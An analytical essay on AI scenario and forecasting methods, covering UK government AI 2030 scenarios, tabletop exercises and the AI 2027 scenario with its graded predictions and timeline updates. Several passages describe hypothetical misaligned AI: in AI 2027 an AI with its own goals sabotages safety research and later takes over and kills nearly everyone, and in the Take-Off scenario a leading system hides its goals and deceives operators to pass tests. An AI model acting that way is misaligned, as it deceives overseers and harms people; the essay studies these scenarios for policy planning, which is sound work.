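The game has continued since then and belongs to a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, which had an income of £306,497 in the year to April 2025, according to Open Charities. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher said he would like to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration. By then, teams could play as OpenAI or DeepSeek. When the designers wrote the rules, they had in mind fears that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology, so the article goes too far in presenting the simulations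 as validating those fears.

Other groups have also used role-play, including the team behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members dealing with a simulated AI-enabled incident. This role was much closer to their own work than the president of China's is to a student's, so their choices are probably better evidence of how a government would react. But an exercise with only one government can't show how its rivals would respond, which is the main reason Intelligence Rising has four teams.

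## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which runs the UK government's foresight work, wrote scenarios that any department could apply to its own plans, whereas a role-playing exercise reaches only the officials who have time to take part. The five scenarios in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) date from 2023, but the government didn't publish them until April 2025. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced them with five new ones in June 2026. GO-Science wrote the new set with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AI advanced a great deal between the two sets, so comparing them shows how quickly official scenarios can age.

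### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

GO-Science wrote the first set quickly, to inform the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Shahar Avin, who co-designed Intelligence Rising. The team listed 27 uncertain factors, such as whether AI could improve itself and whether chips would run short. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

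For each of the five uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, one outcome was AI systems that only responded to prompts, under human oversight, and the other was an early form of AGI that set its own goals and improved itself. This gave 32 possible combinations, which the team cut to 13 using morphological analysis. After the experts voted, the team chose five that it considered diverse and interesting. It scored them from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty and wrote a story for each.

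This procedure favoured variety over likelihood. When the experts judged the outcomes in pairs, they thought high capability fitted best with tightly controlled access, weak safety and little global cooperation. None of the five scenarios had all four features. GO-Science added one that did, called Take-Off, only in 2026.

Both sets leave out any new policy by the UK government, so that officials can add their own and see what difference it makes. In the first set, GO-Science also avoided any largely favourable scenario, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. It tested the scenarios with 32 members of the public, who liked AI Disappoints best because it avoided the dangers of the others.

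For the 2026 set, 13 departments and agencies took part in workshops, and GO-Science names 16 outside experts who reviewed the work or gave advice. GO-Science added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty because the first set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how many jobs it replaces. It also renamed "safety" to "security" and "use" to "adoption". Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but GO-Science describes the elimination and the vote only for the first set. The new scenarios mostly rework the old themes with new evidence.

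### How the first set fared

The five scenarios of 2023 were:

- Unpredictable Advanced AI: powerful open-source agents cause accidents and attacks
- AI Disrupts the Workforce: big companies' specialised systems replace workers
- AI "Wild West": many moderately capable systems circulate, and crime grows
- Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge: a company launches what may be an AGI
- AI Disappoints: progress is slow and investors leave

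Each scenario included "key turning points in 2025", which makes the set easier to check. The table compares the first set with developments that GO-Science reported in 2026.

| Development by mid-2026 | Closest match in the first set | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete long software tasks | Unpredictable Advanced AI, in the late 2020s | Right kind of change, years too late |
| Cheap, capable Chinese models spread worldwide | "Wild West" turning point for 2025: authoritarian states market competitively priced AI | Close |
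| Training models to reason before answering brings large gains | Knife's Edge turning point for 2025: a new architecture revives progress | Close, though the advance came from training |
| Outside funding for AI companies grows by more than 200 percent in 2025 | AI Disappoints turning point for 2025: an "AI bust" | Opposite |
| A few companies lead, with open-weight models about three months behind | None | Missed |

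The Chinese models are the most impressive match, because GO-Science had finished the scenarios a year before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025. But most developments will match at least one scenario in a set that includes both extremes of every uncertainty. Such a set can still fail if events go beyond the extremes or combine in a way that no scenario covers.

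The AI Disappoints scenario describes systems in 2030 that still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video. By 2026, AI had already gone well beyond this low end of the capability scale, so a department that used the scenario that year would have been testing its plans against a future that could no longer happen.

The scenarios placed access on a single scale from controlled to open, and so missed a combination of the two. In the scenarios with highly capable AI, open-source developers either made the breakthrough themselves or fell far behind. In reality, a few companies kept their lead while others released models that were nearly as good and that anyone could download and modify.

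### What GO-Science changed

GO-Science rewrote AI Disappoints as Slow Burn, in which progress slows but companies find new uses for the AI they have. Slow Burn replaces the earlier scenario's 2025 market crash with a correction in 2028, which also occurs in Open Frontier, the successor to "Wild West". AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses could become widespread. Take-Off combines the two earlier scenarios with the most capable AI. It also includes much of Superintelligence, which was only a "wildcard" in the first set, something possible but unlikely by 2030. In Take-Off, AI improves itself rapidly and surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

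The annex on these changes is misleading in one respect, because it compares scores from the 2023 and 2026 scenarios even though the scale changed between them. Open Frontier describes more capable AI than "Wild West" did, despite scoring 1 for capability where "Wild West" scored 3. A 1 in 2026 means AI that outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, while a 3 in 2023 meant moderate improvements, mainly in generating text and video.

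Merging the two most extreme scenarios also left the new set without one that combines high capability with low use. Unpredictable Advanced AI had scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, whereas every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if law, culture or organisational habits get in the way. It reports a similar situation in 2026, when about one in four UK firms used AI and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did.

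GO-Science added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The scenario comes close to breaking the rule against including UK policy, because it depends on safety standards agreed by the EU and the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies, which include the UK. Officials who test a plan against it therefore have to assume that British diplomacy has already succeeded.

### The five scenarios of 2026

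The scores show where each scenario falls within the range GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. A score of 5 is good on security but bad for workers on labour displacement.

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1: expert at coding, weak at open-ended work | 1: the same | 3: can do most remote work | 3: the same, from 2029 | 5: beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
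| Distribution and access | 3: US lead is narrow | 5: many companies and countries compete | 3: several US companies lead | 1: two US companies dominate | 2: a US public-private partnership controls the best systems |
| Security | 4: defences mostly keep up | 2: attackers outpace defenders | 5: systems mostly act as intended | 4: mostly safe, with some serious misuse | 1: the leading system hides its goals |
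| Adoption | 1: wide use, little autonomy | 3: deep use in digital sectors | 4: wide use, held back by computing power | 5: used throughout the economy | 4: rapid, including in critical systems |
| Labour displacement | 1: mainly junior jobs | 3: layoffs in exposed sectors | 2: overall unemployment stable | 4: unemployment at recession levels | 5: unemployment above recession levels |
| Global cooperation | 3: rivalry without major escalation | 2: US and Chinese spheres of influence | 5: allies share safety standards | 1: the UK depends on foreign technology | 1: an arms race |

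Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the scenario but 2 in GO-Science's list of changes.

An annex reduces the capability scores to three trajectories, which departments can use without the full scenarios. In the slowest, AI does many digital tasks as well as people but can't reliably handle open-ended ones or keep skills it learns after release. In the middle one, it matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and automates a large part of AI research, with diminishing returns. In the fastest, AI rapidly improves itself through automated research, and AI systems learn continuously and coordinate faster than people can supervise.

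### How the slowest trajectory looks at the end of 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled human. GO-Science reports that for software engineering this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months, although GO-Science's own annex says it doubles every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months and reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days.

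In GO-Science's slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that take an experienced person days, and writes nearly all code. AI had come close to both by the end of 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports Anthropic's own figure for September. In the same trajectory, AI is still poor at producing novel insights in 2030, although GO-Science already reported early signs of progress in 2026.

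The timing within the two slowest scenarios is therefore hard to believe. In both, progress slows only after 2028, yet AI in 2030 is hardly better at software than it was at the end of 2026. The middle trajectory, which GO-Science describes as a continuation of current trends, has a similar problem. In that scenario, AI in 2030 can complete tasks that take a month (about 170 working hours) or longer. Starting from 27-hour tasks, models would reach that level in about ten months at METR's recent pace and about 19 months at the slower pace, well before 2030 in either case.

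GO-Science warns that METR's figures don't measure messier kinds of work. Its middle trajectory would require AI not only to complete long coding tasks but to make few errors and do most of what a remote worker does, whereas METR's figures are for tasks that models complete only half the time. There is less evidence about negotiation, strategy and learning on the job, partly because they are hard to score automatically. Slow Burn may therefore still describe offices and hospitals in 2030 reasonably well, although its account of software needed revision within six months of publication.

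### Testing a policy against the scenarios

GO-Science suggests three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also examine how a sudden shock would affect a policy, or stress-test the policy against all five scenarios. For stress-testing, GO-Science provides a grid with four questions: what would help or hinder the policy, whether it would have succeeded by 2030, who would gain or lose, and what officials would need to change now.

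Suppose the UK considers a law requiring developers to let AISI test their most capable models before releasing them in Britain. The law and the answers below are invented, but the conditions come from the scenarios.

| Scenario | What helps or hinders | Result in 2030 | What to change now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Defences keep up with most attacks, but many people distrust AI | Modest success: tests reassure cautious buyers | Keep tests cheap enough for smaller firms |
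| Open Frontier | Many suppliers; users can download models and remove their safeguards | Failure: attackers use untested or altered models | Prepare to deal with harm after release |
| Augmented Growth | Allies share standards, but compliance is hard to confirm | Success at home, with some risk from abroad | Work on ways to verify compliance |
| Transformation Economy | Only two companies to test, but the UK depends on both | Success if they cooperate; job losses continue | Negotiate access early and plan separately for unemployment |
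| Take-Off | The US controls access, and the leading system deceives its operators | Failure: the system passes the tests | Secure early access and study how to detect deception |

Who gains and who loses matters most in the Open Frontier scenario. Companies that obey the law pay for the tests and release their products later, while criminals get their models elsewhere. British firms that would have used a foreign open-weight model may lose access to it, with little benefit to safety.

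Officials can then look for measures that help in several scenarios. An agreement with the United States on access would be valuable in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and the UK could seek one before passing any law. In both Open Frontier and Take-Off, the UK would need a plan for dangerous systems already in use. The exercise has turned a proposal for testing models into a broader plan that includes testing.

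The grid doesn't show whether the law is worth its cost. GO-Science doesn't assign likelihoods to the scenarios, so success in three of the five doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of success. The answers also depend on which officials fill in the grid. A team that likes its own policy can easily find a way for it to succeed in every scenario, so it would help to have another department describe how it could fail.

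A shock can be a harder test than any of the scenarios. In one of GO-Science's examples, checks agreed by governments and AI companies fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its possible uses. If that happened in Augmented Growth, the law would stop working in the scenario that had suited it best.

### How departments have used the scenarios

GO-Science says departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to test policies and that it remains in regular demand. It describes only one use in detail, by the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which adapted the new scenarios to examine its own strategies.

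DHSC assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health and care system would use and govern it. It chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. The team then compared their effects on patients, staff, social care and equality. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, coded the anonymised transcripts by theme, and used the results to revise the scenarios.

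This is a serious use of the method, and the interviews added knowledge that the original authors lacked. The choice of scenarios is more questionable. All three have adoption scores of 4 or 5, but a health service could plausibly have access to excellent AI that it can't use because of old computer systems, liability rules or staff shortages. Dropping Slow Burn removed the scenario closest to that problem.

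The case study explains how DHSC adapted the scenarios but doesn't identify a policy that changed as a result. Without such examples, the claim of wide use shows only that officials find the scenarios convenient, not that they make better decisions with them.

### What the method gives up without a causal network

GO-Science's 2026 annex provides some of the material for a causal map by listing how each uncertainty might affect the others. For example, better security could increase labour displacement, because organisations would trust AI to work with less supervision. Higher capability could encourage an arms race and reduce cooperation, and rivalry could in turn speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

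The scenarios don't show how these effects combine. Augmented Growth has the highest security score and low labour displacement, the opposite of what the annex suggests. In the story, displacement stays low because laws, social preferences and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Officials who want to know what would happen if the shortage ended have to work it out themselves. A causal map would include the shortage as a node with an arrow to job losses, so officials could remove it and trace the effects.

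GO-Science also doesn't show which events would lead from one scenario to another or how much warning they would give, though it says that one could turn into another. For example, its outlook for Transformation Economy after 2030 includes a sudden breakthrough that would make that scenario resemble Take-Off. The 2026 scenarios also lack the separate lists of turning points that made the first set easier to check, although officials are still supposed to work out how to tell which future is approaching.

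Officials may have good reasons to accept these losses. They can read a scenario in a few minutes and discuss it in a meeting without special training or software. Thirteen departments and agencies could probably never agree on the arrows in a detailed map, but they can use the same five stories while disagreeing about which is likely. GO-Science wants the scenarios to be a shared baseline for the whole government, so wide use may matter more than precision. A government can also publish a story about mass unemployment more easily than a probability of it, because newspapers would report the probability as an official forecast.

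GO-Science could recover some of what is missing by drawing the six uncertainties as nodes, turning the annex's lists into arrows, and naming two or three observable events that would move the country from one scenario towards another. This would take far less work than the technology map Gruetzemacher proposed, and officials who preferred the stories could ignore the drawing.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

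The Centre for Future Generations used a similar method but defined its uncertainties more precisely. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another, each with a yes-or-no answer. "Automated AI research", for instance, means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. "Powerful open-weight models" means that anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Observers could check whether either condition has been met, whereas GO-Science's scores require judging where reality falls on a scale.

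Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The researchers discarded some as implausible and others as less relevant to policy. For example, they chose not to explore futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, though they said such futures were not unlikely. A government deciding whether to restrict open models would need to consider that possibility. The researchers also say that the UK's use of morphological analysis "further validated" their choice of method, but two teams choosing the same method doesn't show that the method works.

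The endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* come closer to a causal network than anything in the UK scenarios, because a reader can see which event separates two futures and what follows from it. The Plateau scenario divides after a fictional company gambles on a huge training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and society gradually learns to use the AI it has. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and a research group breaks its safeguards. Criminals then use altered copies for a wave of automated hacking, and governments ban the open publication of large models.

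These stories include government responses, so officials can't simply insert their own policy as they can with the UK scenarios. They also give dates, which makes mistakes easier to spot. In Plateau, for example, progress in AI capabilities has largely stalled by late 2026, which had not happened.

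## AI 2027, a scenario written as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the small forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, follows a single route to superhuman AI in great detail, with dates and two endings, rather than mapping a range of possible futures. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". GO-Science attached no likelihoods to its scenarios, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted readers to check theirs against events. They also planned to give prizes for the best rival scenarios.

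The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative.

### One path and one fork

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By early 2026 the company uses its AI to improve AI software 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. A year later the AI can do nearly all coding, and China steals the company's best model. During 2027 each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, until OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. The AI has also developed goals of its own. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks the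 findings to the press, and a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

In the race ending, development continues. The AI gradually takes over running the company, the government and a fast-growing robot economy, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works.

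The authors thought the race ending more likely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that they added the other ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too confident. They also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics believable. Their failure shows that international politics is the hardest part of a hopeful plan to fill in.

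### Writing one period at a time

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises similar to Intelligence Rising. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

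Lifland and others had already tried a version of this process with a group. In *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, he describes how participants each wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to superintelligence, then discussed and revised their scenarios in groups of three. The discussion used conditional questions, such as when a reader would expect superintelligence if the first two stages of someone else's scenario came true. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. A student group later ran a version without the conditional questions and added forecasts of seven test scores, which were too many for the time available.

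Each workshop participant ends up with a separate story, so the group never has to agree on a shared set of arrows, as it would in scenario network mapping. Nobody combines the stories during the workshop, but an organiser could do so afterwards by looking for events that several people had placed before the same milestone.

A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step will contain too few unlikely events. Lifland gives the example of a world in which something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who always chooses the likelier outcome will write three years in which nothing extraordinary happens, although the chance of at least one such event in that time is about 67 percent. The team therefore included some unlikely events on purpose, and Lifland thinks they should perhaps have included more. Including them makes the story more realistic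 as a whole, but readers can't treat each event as the team's best guess.

### What the models contributed

AI 2027 draws to different degrees on separately published forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, timelines (when AI reaches a milestone) and takeoff (how quickly it goes from there to superintelligence). The authors finished most of the computing forecast early and used its numbers directly. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and chose the one they considered most likely, although Lifland recalls giving it only about a 10 or 20 percent chance. The takeoff forecast helped them space out the milestones of 2027.

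The timelines model came late and had little effect on the scenario. The story's date was Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, and Lifland says that moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The model is mostly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, so it is weak independent support for the date. The difficulty of moving the date is also a disadvantage of using a single story, because on a map someone can delay one node and see what else moves.

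*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" would arrive if no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption intervened. One part of the method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The forecaster has to decide how fast the horizon will grow and how long it must be for AI to fully automate coding.

Lifland gave 45 percent weight to exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long, 45 percent to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10 percent to slower growth. The first two assumptions lead to very different forecasts. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, infinitely many doublings take 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years. If every doubling took six months, the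 horizon would grow about a thousandfold in that time. If each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

Lifland argues that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because an AI that is better than people at everything could finish a task of any length. He also thinks that moving from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither implies a date. When the interviewer asked why the curve should shoot up in 2027 rather than 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set the curve mainly by intuition and partly by fitting past data.

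Outside critics, including Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, found further faults in the model. Lifland accepted several of these criticisms and corrected the model. Partly as a result, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He rejected titotal's broader argument that such modelling has little value.

### The most likely year and the median

When the scenario appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent and 2029 10 percent, and spread the other 55 percent over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030 or later.

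Many readers missed the distinction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspapers that wrote as if the authors had been confident about 2027. It also lists some that compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated how much later the forecast had become. The authors had stated their uncertainty in the scenario, but they also put the year in the title. They added a clearer note to the website in November 2025.

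They also described the scenario in more than one way. The website calls it their "best guess", while Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning AI advances faster in it than in about four fifths of the futures they considered plausible. These claims differ enough that a critic needs to know which one to test.

### The score so far

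In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. They put the overall pace at about 0.65 and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on track. In August they also assessed the first half of 2026. The table shows some results from both gradings.

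| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 (up from 72%) | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Other companies are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | The top American companies are within about 2 months of one another |
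| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leader's security can stop criminal hackers and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Probably not achieved |

The figure of 0.65 depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averages within categories first, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. Weighting every prediction equally gives a higher mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The reason for averaging by category is sensible, but the range from 0.58 to 0.84 is wide enough to move the forecast by many months.

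The coding predictions are hard to score because the authors had published the wrong curve. Progress in METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph. Progress fell furthest behind the prediction most important to the story, which was how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors explain that they had overestimated this speedup at the start of 2025, so the actual speedup at the end of the year was roughly what they had estimated for the beginning.

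*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the pace in August had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because the authors had removed old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where the SWE-bench miss had been large. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error, though they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

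No outsider appears to have published a comparable grading of AI 2027. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and found that its technical forecasts mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The misses about China and public opinion in 2026 fit that pattern, which matters because both endings of AI 2027 depend on political decisions.

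A single pace also assumes that events are following the scenario's path, only faster or slower, and the authors use it this way. At a pace of 0.65, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would stretch to about 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. But a pace can't describe progress toward an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the merger in China. If the merger never happens, the scenario would need a new account of the later events that depend on it, such as the form of the race between the two countries.

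### Later, then earlier

The authors have published their forecasts often enough for readers to trace how their views changed. These are their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft of AI 2027 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
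| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025, the authors moved their forecast to later dates as they corrected their model and progress fell behind the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster and new coding agents had impressed the authors.

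By August 2026 they were relying less on time horizons. Their preferred method used "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would correspond to an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

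This is easier to follow than an infinite time horizon, but the inputs are still uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's employees reported 4. METR considered its own figure too low because of who took part. Starting from 1.2, the same method gives about May 2029. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the employee surveys suggest, it gives late 2027.

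The August forecasts combined this method with others based on time horizons and revenue. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave him similar dates. However, the same person had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

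### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at only 50 percent. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

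Their main evidence was an 11-week investigation by METR, which examined data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed.

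The AI Futures Project concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). It estimated that this put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. The figure covers overall progress, so it can't be compared directly with the scenario's 1.5 for software in early 2026, but it bears on the same question as the prediction that reality lagged most in February. Within a year, this speedup had become the project's main reason for thinking the scenario too slow.

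The estimate is uncertain. METR told the project that it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI's share is still 80 percent, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6 times. METR also concluded that faster growth in training computation could not explain the change, but outsiders can't check this conclusion because METR removed the supporting evidence from the public report.

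The November result was also unexpected under the project's own model, which gave an acceleration of this size less than a 4 percent chance even with Kokotajlo's settings. The authors kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which moved the median date for a superhuman researcher to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a legitimate way to use new evidence if the model is basically sound, but the authors could not say with confidence why it had been wrong. If the model needs repair, the few simulated futures that matched may be unreliable too.

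In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied the automation of AI research but learned nothing about the next step, from superhuman researchers to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may require data from outside AI laboratories, which faster research can't supply. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

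Lifland had given a partial answer to the first point in the AXRP interview. He argued that if coding automation arrives early, capability must have required less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, and the remaining steps will probably require less as well. This is a good argument for some connection between the two, but an outside bottleneck is still possible. Lifland gave about a 20 percent chance that getting from automated coding to superintelligence would take more than ten years. On the second point, the authors had published the update quickly and asked readers to correct mistakes.

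The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He advises against any plan whose success depends on whether the critical events come in 2027.

### Is one story enough?

The obvious objection to a single detailed story is that its details are almost certainly wrong, and readers tend to find detailed stories too believable. The authors accept that their path is only one of many. Lifland replies that a vague account is more likely to be true but gives people less to argue with, while specific claims let others say exactly where they disagree. This specificity did expose errors in what the scenario said about China's AI projects and the gap between American companies, which a vaguer document could not have gotten wrong.

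This defence would be stronger if other people had written competing stories of similar quality. Comparing them event by event would give planners some of what a map provides. Lifland was disappointed that so few good ones appeared, given how much attention AI 2027 received. When only one scenario is prominent, people can come to treat its path as the default even if they reject its date.

Some of its claims are also hard to score, whatever the pace of events. A reader of the February grading pointed out that nobody can measure whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it really has the goals its developers intended, the way they can measure test scores and revenue. The split between the two endings depends on whether the AI is aligned. Current evidence about AI agents that cheat or deceive may make the story's account of misaligned goals more or less plausible, but it can't settle which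 ending would follow.

### A scenario that recommends

In July 2026 the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, used the scenario form for a different purpose in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two countries rely on what the authors call "mutually assured compute destruction", an echo of nuclear deterrence. In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

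The authors call this course Plan A and compare it with four alternatives. They recommend it but don't expect governments to follow it, and they predict what would happen if governments did. Plan A is therefore closer to the normative scenarios of the French school.

Plan A makes a conditional claim, that an agreement on these terms would lead to the results described, so the lack of an agreement in 2029 would not make it a failed forecast. Readers can't test this claim against events unless governments try something similar. Until then, they can ask whether inspectors could detect secret AI projects, whether each country would have reason to comply, and whether another plan would do better. They can also ask how much the outcome depends on luck, since describing one successful path does not show that success is likely.

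The authors suggest a test called "scenario scrutiny", in which anyone who proposes a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible story where it works. They recommend this because the attempt often reveals gaps. Lifland says that writing Plan A forced the team to decide what the rules of a treaty would be. The test's weakness is that the policy's supporters write the story and can choose what goes well. An opponent's story of how the same plan fails would be a useful second test.

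In a comment on the launch post, a reader named Tóth Csaba objected that the plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will see AI much as safety researchers do. He also thought it neglected the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies. Both objections concern the plan's political steps, and politics was the part of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting that had held up worst.

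The project's own November forecast caused a more immediate problem, because an agreement in 2029 comes too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. The authors had said they chose a timeline only because a concrete story needs one. In November they called for an immediate pause or substantial slowdown, ideally followed by an international agreement. The proposed terms may still apply, but the sequence of events leading up to them needs rewriting.

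### What it did for governance

AI 2027 reached far more people than the technical mapping papers did. Lifland says the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, recommended it as a way to notice important questions, but added that nobody has a crystal ball. Lifland also believes it led many people to work on AI safety and gave them a clearer idea of the danger than they would have got elsewhere, but he cites no survey.

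Its effect on officials is harder to establish. US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, but it doesn't say the scenario led to the invitation, and he was already well known for leaving OpenAI and criticising it. Neither is evidence that a government changed a policy because of the scenario.

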